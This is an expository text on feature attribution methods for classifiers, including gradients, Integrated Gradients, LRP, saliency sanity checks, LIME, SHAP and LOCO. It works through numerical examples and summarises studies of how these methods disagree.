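Both outputs change from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (3, 1). Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the upper version but 2 and −1 for the lower one. Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that fail, but the version of LRP above does not fail on pure ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input.

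| Method | Score of x in the saturation example | Scores for x₁·x₂ | Completeness | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 and 1 | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 and 1 | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Depends on σ | 1 and 1 | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1 | No rule for products | Yes, without products | No |
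| LRP (ε version) | 0 | Depends on the rule for products | Only without constants | Not in general |

### Choosing a baseline

Changing the baseline changes what the attribution scores explain, as well as their values. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0), and −1.5 and −1.5 from (2, 2). Each pair correctly accounts for the change in output between its baseline and (1, 1). An applicant's income may count in favour of a loan when the baseline is the average applicant, and against it when the baseline is a typical successful applicant. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) finds that features with high scores under one baseline can be irrelevant under another.

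A feature whose value equals the baseline always scores zero under Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, a black cat's fur scores zero, however much the classifier relies on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. A black image usually qualifies, but so does an image of random noise. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline based on what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence under study. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common choices: the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and a sample of training examples over which the user averages the scores.

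### Scores for words

A language model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its *embedding*. Each of these numbers has a slope because it can change smoothly, unlike a word such as "boring". The user has to combine the hundreds or thousands of slopes for each token into one score.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to score tokens from gradients. One measures the size of the gradient by adding up either the absolute values or the squares of the slopes. The other, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the matching number in the token's embedding and adds up the products. If a token has the embedding (1, 2, −1) and the slopes (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the absolute values add up to 0.8, but the products add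 up to 0. The same token could therefore rank at the top under one method and at the bottom under the other.

For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding in the baseline to zero. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small ones. They applied the method to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" scored highly for numerical answers, as expected, but "charles" scored highly for a yes/no answer. The name is irrelevant to the type of question, so this may well be a spurious correlation.

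### The randomisation checks of 2018

Software that finds edges in photographs uses no classifier, but it produces a picture similar to a convincing saliency map that highlights the outline of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the trained model at all.

The model test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the original. The data test shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't show what the network has learned. The experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

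Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, passed the model test because their maps changed substantially. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they ranked pixels by signed score instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is random.

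The model test first appeared in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to that paper, argues that its results for Integrated Gradients came from the way it measured similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero whatever the network. These shared zeros push the correlation between absolute scores close to 1. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as when the image is multiplied by random numbers. Sundararajan and Taly didn't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

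Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit, so even a good method would give similar maps. They built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered, for example by placing an espresso next to a baboon and labelling the pair "espresso". On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the sanity checks and highlighted the correct object.

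Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that maps of pure noise score very well on the randomisation test, because one noise map never resembles another. They also found that randomising upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact, since a feature that the lower layers don't respond to can't affect the output. When they blurred parts of images in order of importance, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that had scored higher on the randomisation test.

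Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, and several of Binder's co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so both groups had a method to defend. Their technical points hold, though, and are easy to check. The principle behind the test is also still sound, because scores that don't depend on the model can't be used to explain it. But passing the test is weak evidence for a method, and a failure may come from the images or the similarity measure rather than the method. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, used it to vet a new image classifier that produces its own saliency maps.

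### Attention and large language models

Large language models are *transformers*, whose main component is *attention*. For each token, an attention layer computes weights over the tokens and uses them to average vectors called *values*. The weights come from multiplying other vectors and applying a softmax. The original rules of LRP don't cover these multiplications, because the quantities being multiplied all depend on the input.

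Researchers have adapted LRP to attention in two main ways. Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights as constants, so only the values receive a share of the output. Achtibat and colleagues (2024) introduced *AttnLRP*, which splits the output equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. Arras and colleagues show that both versions are equivalent to gradient times input with a few changes to the backward pass. Their code ran AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing software.

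They also tested the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides the output score among tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
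| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Gradient times input did no better than chance on GPT-2, and the size of the gradient did little better than chance on Llama. The best method differed between model families, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Their test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb does so because of the subject. If the model relied on another cue, a method that correctly identified that cue would score lower.

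*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares attribution scores with the change in BERT's output when one token is masked at a time. On short film-review extracts, the correlation was 0.52 for LRP with constant attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. Arras and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two LRP versions for BERT. On longer reviews, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Masking single tokens is also an imperfect standard, because if either of two words is enough for a verdict, masking only one changes nothing.

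You et al. also prove that AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, splitting the output equally at each multiplication gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. They then trained a small attention network without a softmax and ran it with its multiplications in two different orders. The predictions were the same, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

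*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes relevance propagation easier to apply by attaching its rules to the basic operations that deep-learning software already records for computing gradients, so the rules don't have to be rewritten for each type of network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) turns local scores into global ones for forecasting models by averaging each feature's absolute score over many inputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients and compares the probability of a model's response with and without the information from one token of the prompt.

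## Attribution from removing or replacing features

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a feature. A more direct approach is to remove the feature, rerun the classifier and measure how much the output changes. This works for any classifier the user can run, including decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps.

Most classifiers need a value for every feature, though, so the user has to decide what "away" means. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which output they watch (such as one prediction or the error over a whole data set), and how they turn the results into scores. The main ways to remove a feature are:

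| What takes the feature's place | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed value | A grey square over part of a photograph |
| A blurred version | The same part of the photograph, out of focus |
| A value from another example | The blood pressure of a random patient |
| A value that fits the other features | The blood pressure of a patient of similar age and weight |
| Nothing | A new classifier, trained without the feature |

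Covert and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't fully remove a feature, because large shapes such as mountains survive it.

The choice of replacement value can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution score. In Jurafsky and Martin's film-review classifier, the logarithm of the review's length is 4.19 and has a coefficient of 0.7. Replacing it with zero lowers the classifier's score by 2.93, so length seems to count in favour of a positive verdict. If the average review has a value of 5.0, replacing 4.19 with that average raises the classifier's score by 0.57, so length seems to count against a positive verdict. Zero is also an odd replacement here because it implies a one-word review, while another feature still counts three positive words.

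### Occlusion

*Occlusion* removes one feature or region at a time and scores it by how much the output drops. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether an image classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position.

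One picture showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest group of activations in a late layer responded to the writing on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The most strongly active internal feature is therefore not always the one that matters most to the prediction.

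For text, occlusion deletes one word at a time. If the classifier is linear and the replacement value is zero, a feature's score is exactly its coefficient times its value, as in the film-review table. Scoring n features takes n + 1 runs of the classifier.

Removing features one at a time can underestimate their importance when one can substitute for another. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "brilliant" and 0 otherwise, and a review contains both words. Deleting either word leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both words a score of 0, although they are the only words in the review that affect the output. If the classifier instead requires both words, deleting either one lowers the output to 0. Each word scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, which is twice the change in the output from deleting both.

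### The smallest set of words that changes the class

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, look for a set of words instead of scoring each word. Removing the whole set changes the document's class, but removing only some of its words does not. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for a positive classification, the explanation is the pair, whereas if the classifier requires both, each word is an explanation by itself.

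Trying every combination would take far too long for most documents, so their search works as follows:

1. Delete each word on its own. Any word whose deletion changes the class is an explanation.
2. Among the deletions that didn't change the class, take the one that moved the score furthest towards the other class, and try deleting each remaining word along with it.
3. Repeat with the most promising combination so far, skipping any that contain an explanation already found.

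For a linear classifier, this means deleting words in order of coefficient times value, and Martens and Provost prove that the first set found is as small as possible. The proof doesn't extend to non-linear classifiers, for which a smaller set may exist. But when they searched further, fewer than 1% of explanations got shorter, and only by one word.

They tested the method on classifiers that keep advertisements off adult web pages, using 25,706 pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. One page scored 0.89, where any score above zero meant "adult". Removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" lowered the score to −0.01. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search found explanations for 84% of a linear model's classifications. These explanations used 15 words and took about three seconds to find, on average. For a non-linear model, the search found explanations for 82% of classifications,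 with an average of 11 words, but took almost three minutes on average because the model ran slowly.

The experiment also shows that a list of large coefficients can reveal little about single decisions. Martens and Provost counted a page as explained by the top k words on the list if some explanation used only those words. They needed more than 2,000 words to explain half of the pages, and "porn" was not among the first 700. Pages differ so much in their wording that most classifications depend on words far down the list.

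Some explanations revealed mistakes in the labels. One page was labeled as having no adult content, but the search had to remove 35 words, many of them explicit, before the classifier's output matched that label.

### LIME

*LIME*, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates a complicated classifier near one input with a small linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

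1. Make many copies of the input and remove random parts of each, such as words from a text or patches of similar pixels from an image.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. Copies close to the original count most.
4. Use the lasso to pick at most K words or patches, then fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which of them are present.

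The small model's coefficients are the attribution scores. They can be read like those of any linear classifier, but they describe the original classifier's behaviour only near one input.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of new messages, but the explanation of one prediction gave a reason to distrust it. "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, had high scores. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

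The two-word example shows how the weights affect the scores. Suppose that LIME samples all four versions of the review (both words, either word alone, neither word) equally often, and that each deletion halves a copy's weight. Each word then scores 0.33 if either is enough and 0.67 if both are necessary. With equal weights, the scores are 0.5 in both cases. As σ shrinks, the scores approach those from occlusion, which are 0 and 1 respectively. The scores therefore depend on the user's choice of σ, and nothing about the classifier determines the right value.

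A linear model can also fail to explain a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, since the tone covers the whole picture. They suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on the copies, so that users can spot a poor approximation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a classifier, the members are features and the winnings are the output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

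φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if we add all features in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding the feature, over all possible orders.

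The words "superb" and "brilliant" can be added in only two orders. If either word is enough, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If both words are necessary, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each word again has a value of 0.5.

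| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Smallest set | Both words together | Either word alone |
| LIME, if each deletion halves the weight | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values correct the misleading zeros from occlusion, and they add up to the total change in output. But they are the same for both classifiers, so someone who wants to know whether one word can replace the other has to delete each word separately and then both together.

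Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced *SHAP* ("Shapley additive explanations"), which defines v(S) as the classifier's expected output when we know only the features in S. They consider explanations that add up one score per feature, and prove that only Shapley values have these three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the scores and a starting value add up to the classifier's output.
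- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- *Consistency*: if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its score doesn't fall.

The theorem gives a unique answer only after the user defines what "absent" means. The expected output is hard to compute exactly, so software usually fills in the absent features with values from other examples, as if the features were independent. If they aren't, filling in values that fit the known features can give different scores.

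For a linear classifier with independent features, the SHAP score of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). If 30% of film reviews contain an exclamation mark, the SHAP score for that feature in the film-review example is 2.0 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6 instead of 0, because not having an exclamation mark lowers the review's score relative to the average.

LIME's weights generally violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the example where either word is enough and each deletion halves the weight, the small linear model predicts 1.11 for the full review, but the classifier outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* keeps LIME's regression but drops its penalty and gives a copy with k of n features present the weight

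(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With these weights, the coefficients are Shapley values. For a ten-word text, a copy with one word or nine words has 70 times the weight of a copy with five. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to copies that have lost nearly everything.

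### Cost and sampling noise

Exact Shapley values require the output for every set of features, which means about a million sets for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Martens and Provost note that one early sampling method could handle about 200 features but took hours. Some models allow shortcuts. When a decision tree tests an absent feature, one version of SHAP for trees follows both branches and averages the results. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass to neural networks.

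For other models, software estimates the scores from a random sample of orders or sets, so two estimates for the same prediction can differ. Suppose adding a feature raises the output by 1 in half of all orders and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.5, but an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.05, so the feature could easily rank below one whose value is 0.45. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the classifier than direct sampling for similar accuracy.

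LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest (an average of 1,000 decision trees) with 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

They also described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant copies have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, and warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Low weights alone don't remove noise, since they also leave fewer copies that affect the fit. If the classifier's output were a weighted sum of the words present, least squares would find the same coefficients from almost any sample of copies. The noise comes from the part of the classifier's behaviour that a linear model can't fit, so it is likely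 to be worst where the explanation is least accurate. An easy check is to run LIME several times with different random copies and see whether the top words stay the same.

### Importance over a whole data set

The usual way to turn SHAP scores into a global ranking is to average their absolute values over the training data. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers, all of whom used such rankings. Some knew, though, that the average hides features that are rare but have a large effect when present, like the word "unwatchable" in film reviews. Okeson and colleagues suggest also ranking features by other statistics, such as the difference between their highest and lowest scores, which would put "unwatchable" above "good". When they showed seven developers several rankings side by side, the developers became less sure that they understood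 the model, because they saw more of its irregularities.

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a classifier's error from shuffling one feature's values among the examples. Fisher and colleagues' model reliance is a version that divides the error after shuffling by the error before, instead of taking the difference. Neither measure requires retraining the classifier.

*Leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO) trains a second model without the feature and compares the errors of the two models on new data. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of measure *algorithm reliance* because it describes what a learning algorithm can do without the feature, rather than how one particular model uses it.

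For the flu classifier that puts all its weight on the Celsius column, shuffling that column damages the predictions, so its permutation importance is high, while the unused Fahrenheit column scores zero. LOCO gives both columns a score of about zero, because a model trained without one can use the other. Permutation importance here measures how much the model depends on a column, whereas LOCO measures whether the column adds information about the label once the other columns are known.

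### Why correlated features look unimportant after refitting

The same thing happens, less completely, when two features are correlated but not identical. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, simulated ten features, each with a variance of 1, and a numerical outcome

Y = 5X₁ + noise

The second feature, X₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of ρ with X₁. The remaining features are irrelevant.

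The part of Y that the features can predict, 5X₁, has a variance of 25. Without X₁, a model can still use X₂ to predict a fraction ρ² of that variance. If the loss is squared error, the LOCO score of X₁ is the remaining variance, 25(1 − ρ²). The score is 24 when the correlation ρ is 0.2 and 9 when it is 0.8, even though X₁ has the same effect on Y in both cases.

Du and colleagues prove that the LOCO score can be obtained without refitting, by replacing X₁ with random values consistent with the other features and halving the resulting rise in squared error. Either way, the score falls because X₂ already supplies much of the information in X₁.

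A global version of the Shapley value splits the overlap between the features. It defines v(S) as the variance that the best model can predict from the features in S. At a correlation of 0.8, v(S) is 25 for X₁ alone, 16 for X₂ alone and 25 for both. Averaging each feature's added variance over the two orders of adding them gives (25 + 9)/2 = 17 for X₁ and (16 + 0)/2 = 8 for X₂.

Du and colleagues' own method, *disentangled feature importance*, converts the features into new variables that are independent of one another, computes the importance of each new variable, and divides that importance among the original features according to how strongly each one varies with the new variable. At a correlation of 0.8, the two new variables that matter have importances of 20 and 5. X₁ receives 80% of the first and 20% of the second, for a total of 17, and X₂ receives the remaining 8. These totals equal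 the Shapley values in this example, but the two methods differ in general.

The table gives the exact scores from these formulas. The permutation importance scores are for a model that has learned the true equation, and each is half the rise in error, which puts it on the same scale as the other scores.

| Measure | X₁ at 0.2 | X₂ at 0.2 | X₁ at 0.8 | X₂ at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 24 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
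| Permutation importance | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 24.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 8 |
| Disentangled importance | 24.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 8 |

In the simulations, the scores had to be estimated from 2,000 observations, using random forests. Averaged over 100 repetitions, they showed the same pattern. All the methods picked out X₁ at a correlation of 0.2. At 0.8, the LOCO score of X₁ shrank, while its Shapley value and disentangled importance stayed at 16 or more.

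A LOCO score of 9 correctly measures how much accuracy someone would lose by no longer measuring X₁, but it is a poor guide to how strongly Y depends on X₁. The score of 8 for X₂ could mislead in the opposite direction by suggesting that Y depends on X₂, which doesn't appear in the equation. Du and colleagues say that a large disentangled score means that a feature carries predictive information, possibly shared with other features, not that a model needs the feature. They recommend measures like LOCO for choosing which features to keep.

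They also used their method to explain predictions of whether a sample of HIV resists a particular antibody. The data had 611 samples and 832 features in 14 groups. The three highest-scoring groups described the antibody's binding site, the sites that vary along with it, and sites where attached sugars may affect the antibody. These groups overlap so much that a measure like LOCO could treat much of their information as redundant.

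The methods also differ in how much computation they need. LOCO trains one extra model per feature, and the global Shapley value needs a model for every set of features, or for a large sample of those sets. Disentangled importance avoids this refitting, but it has to estimate the conversion to independent variables, which is difficult when there are many features and few observations.

### Inputs unlike the training data

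Removing or replacing features often produces inputs unlike any in the classifier's training data. Masking part of a photograph can leave a grey square, which real photographs rarely contain. Deleting half the words in a review leaves ungrammatical text, and shuffling the Celsius column creates patients whose two temperature readings contradict each other. Training does little to constrain the output for such inputs, so a change in output may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the feature's usual role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this among the common failure modes of attribution methods.

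For example, a deep flu classifier might use only the Celsius column for real patients, but give erratic outputs when the two columns show different temperatures. Shuffling the Fahrenheit column would raise the error and make the column look important, even though it never affects predictions for real patients. In Zeiler and Fergus's experiment, the switch from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" suggests that the network was still responding sensibly to the rest of the picture. A fall in probability without such a switch would be harder to interpret. The same problem arises when researchers test an explanation by deleting its highest-scoring features.

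Covert and colleagues describe several remedies. The user can fill the gap with output from a generative model, such as a network that paints a plausible background over the missing part of a photograph. The user can also hide random features during training, so that the classifier learns to treat a zero as a missing value, or train a second model to imitate the original classifier when some features are hidden. With these last two remedies, the scores describe the differently trained classifier or the imitation rather than the original.

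Covert and colleagues favour averaging the output over values that fit the remaining features, which they argue is the only approach consistent with the rules of probability. But realistic replacements can restore the information the user meant to remove. If a patient's Fahrenheit reading is 102.2, the only Celsius reading that fits is 39, so replacing the Celsius reading changes nothing. The Celsius column therefore scores zero, even if the classifier uses no other feature.

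## Where coefficient and attribution rankings agree and differ

Researchers developed most attribution methods for models without coefficients, but they also work on linear classifiers. In a linear classifier, you can calculate the attribution scores by hand and see how ranking features by attribution relates to ranking them by coefficient.

### One formula for linear models

Take a linear classifier with the score w·x + b, an input x and a baseline x′. Three quite different procedures give feature j the same attribution score:

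wⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′)

- Gradient times (input minus baseline) multiplies the slope by the feature's distance from its baseline value. The slope of a linear classifier is wⱼ everywhere.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies the same distance by the average slope, which is again wⱼ because the slope is constant.
- SHAP averages the effect of switching feature j from its baseline value to its actual value over all possible orders. In a linear classifier that effect is wⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′) in every order.

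Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also equal gradient times input on a linear model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked the identity on a linear classifier with 32,768 features and got perfect agreement, which they present as a test of their code, not a finding. If the baseline is a set of examples, xⱼ′ becomes the feature's average over that set, which gives the formula Lundberg and Lee derived for SHAP.

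The identity holds only if all the methods explain the log-odds, because the probability is not a linear function of the features. The methods must also share a baseline, and SHAP must replace features independently of one another. If SHAP instead fills in values that fit the remaining features, a feature with a coefficient of zero can receive a nonzero score because it is correlated with one that the classifier uses.

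Part of the agreement also holds for some non-linear models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) shows that Integrated Gradients and single-baseline SHAP agree on any additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature. For f = x₁² + x₂ at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both give scores of 9 and 1. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 18, because it multiplies the slope at x₁ = 3, which is 6, by 3.

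A neural network can also behave almost like a linear model. Ancona and colleagues tested whether the scores of any n features add up to the change in output from removing those features together. They prove that all five of their methods pass this test for every n only if the model behaves linearly. A shallow network that classified film reviews came close to behaving linearly. The methods gave equivalent scores, which suggests that each word contributed to the output regardless of its context.

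### Two rankings from one linear classifier

The attribution formula includes both the coefficient and the feature's value, so the two rankings can differ even when every attribution method agrees. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger coefficient, so the next dollar should go into it. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

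A baseline other than zero can change the sign as well. Here is an invented linear classifier for loan applications, where a positive score favours approval and the baseline is the average applicant:

| Feature | Coefficient | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Income (in $10,000s) | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Years in current job | 0.2 | 14 | 8 | 1.2 |

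The attribution scores exactly reverse the order of the coefficients. Missed payments has the largest coefficient but an attribution score of zero, because this applicant has missed the average number of payments. Income has a positive coefficient because earning more would help this applicant, and a negative attribution score because earning less than average has hurt the application.

The coefficients, together with how far each feature can realistically move, are therefore the better guide to what would change the decision. The attribution scores better explain why this applicant's score differs from the average.

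### From local scores to a global ranking

To rank features for the whole classifier, an analyst has to combine the scores from many inputs. Suppose the applicant above is the first of four, and the baseline is the average of those four.

| Feature | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 | Mean score | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
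| Income | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Years in current job | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The mean of the signed scores is zero for every feature. This always happens when a linear classifier's baseline is the average of the inputs being scored, because differences from an average cancel out. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation but loses the direction of each feature's influence.

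Signed averages are still useful for comparing a group with everyone else. Applicants 2 and 4 have never missed a payment, and their mean score for missed payments is 1.0, which measures how much their record helps them relative to the average applicant.

Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences, using 100 other sentences as the baseline. For their linear classifier, each feature's average score equals its coefficient times the difference between the feature's averages in the two samples. Both samples came from random splits of the same data, so this difference is presumably mostly due to chance.

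For a linear classifier with an average baseline, a feature's mean absolute attribution score equals |wⱼ| times its average distance from its mean. The size of its standardised coefficient is |wⱼ| times its standard deviation. If all the features are normally distributed, the two measures are proportional and rank the features identically. King objects that standardised coefficients mix an effect with the spread of one data set, and this objection therefore applies to global SHAP rankings too.

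The two rankings can differ for rare yes/no features. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, the common word "good" has a standardised coefficient about four times as large as that of the rare word "unwatchable", but a mean absolute SHAP score 64 times as large.

### How often methods agree on the same model

Logistic regression is convenient for testing attribution methods because its log-odds split exactly into one term per feature, wⱼxⱼ. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) fitted it to 20 data sets and compared LIME and SHAP scores with these terms using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP, and SHAP's results ranged from 0.90 on one data set to −0.30 on another.

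These numbers make SHAP look worse than it is. The products wⱼxⱼ use a baseline of zero, but SHAP compares each value with a sample of the data, so even exact SHAP scores could rank the features in a different order from the products. Rescaling the numerical features differently raised SHAP's average to 0.62 and lowered LIME's to 0.32, although the models' accuracy barely changed.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) drew wide attention to disagreement between explanation methods. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Based on the interviews, the paper defines six measures of agreement. Four compare two methods' lists of the top k features. One of these is the share of features that appear in both lists, and the other three count only shared features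 that also have the same position, the same sign or both. The remaining two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features, using either rank correlation or the share of pairs in the same order.

They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The linear formula predicts this split, because gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by feature values and the other two don't.

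Agreement was lower for text. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of similar pixels or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

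Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for a choice were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Relying on intuition is risky here because an auditor is often looking for behaviour that nobody expected. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper highlights that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

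In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright argue that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. They sort them into four groups:

| Methods | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | How sensitive the output is to the feature |
| Gradient times input, most versions of LRP | The feature's contribution relative to zero or another built-in baseline |
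| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Its contribution relative to a baseline the user chooses |
| SHAP and its variants for neural networks | Its contribution relative to the average prediction |

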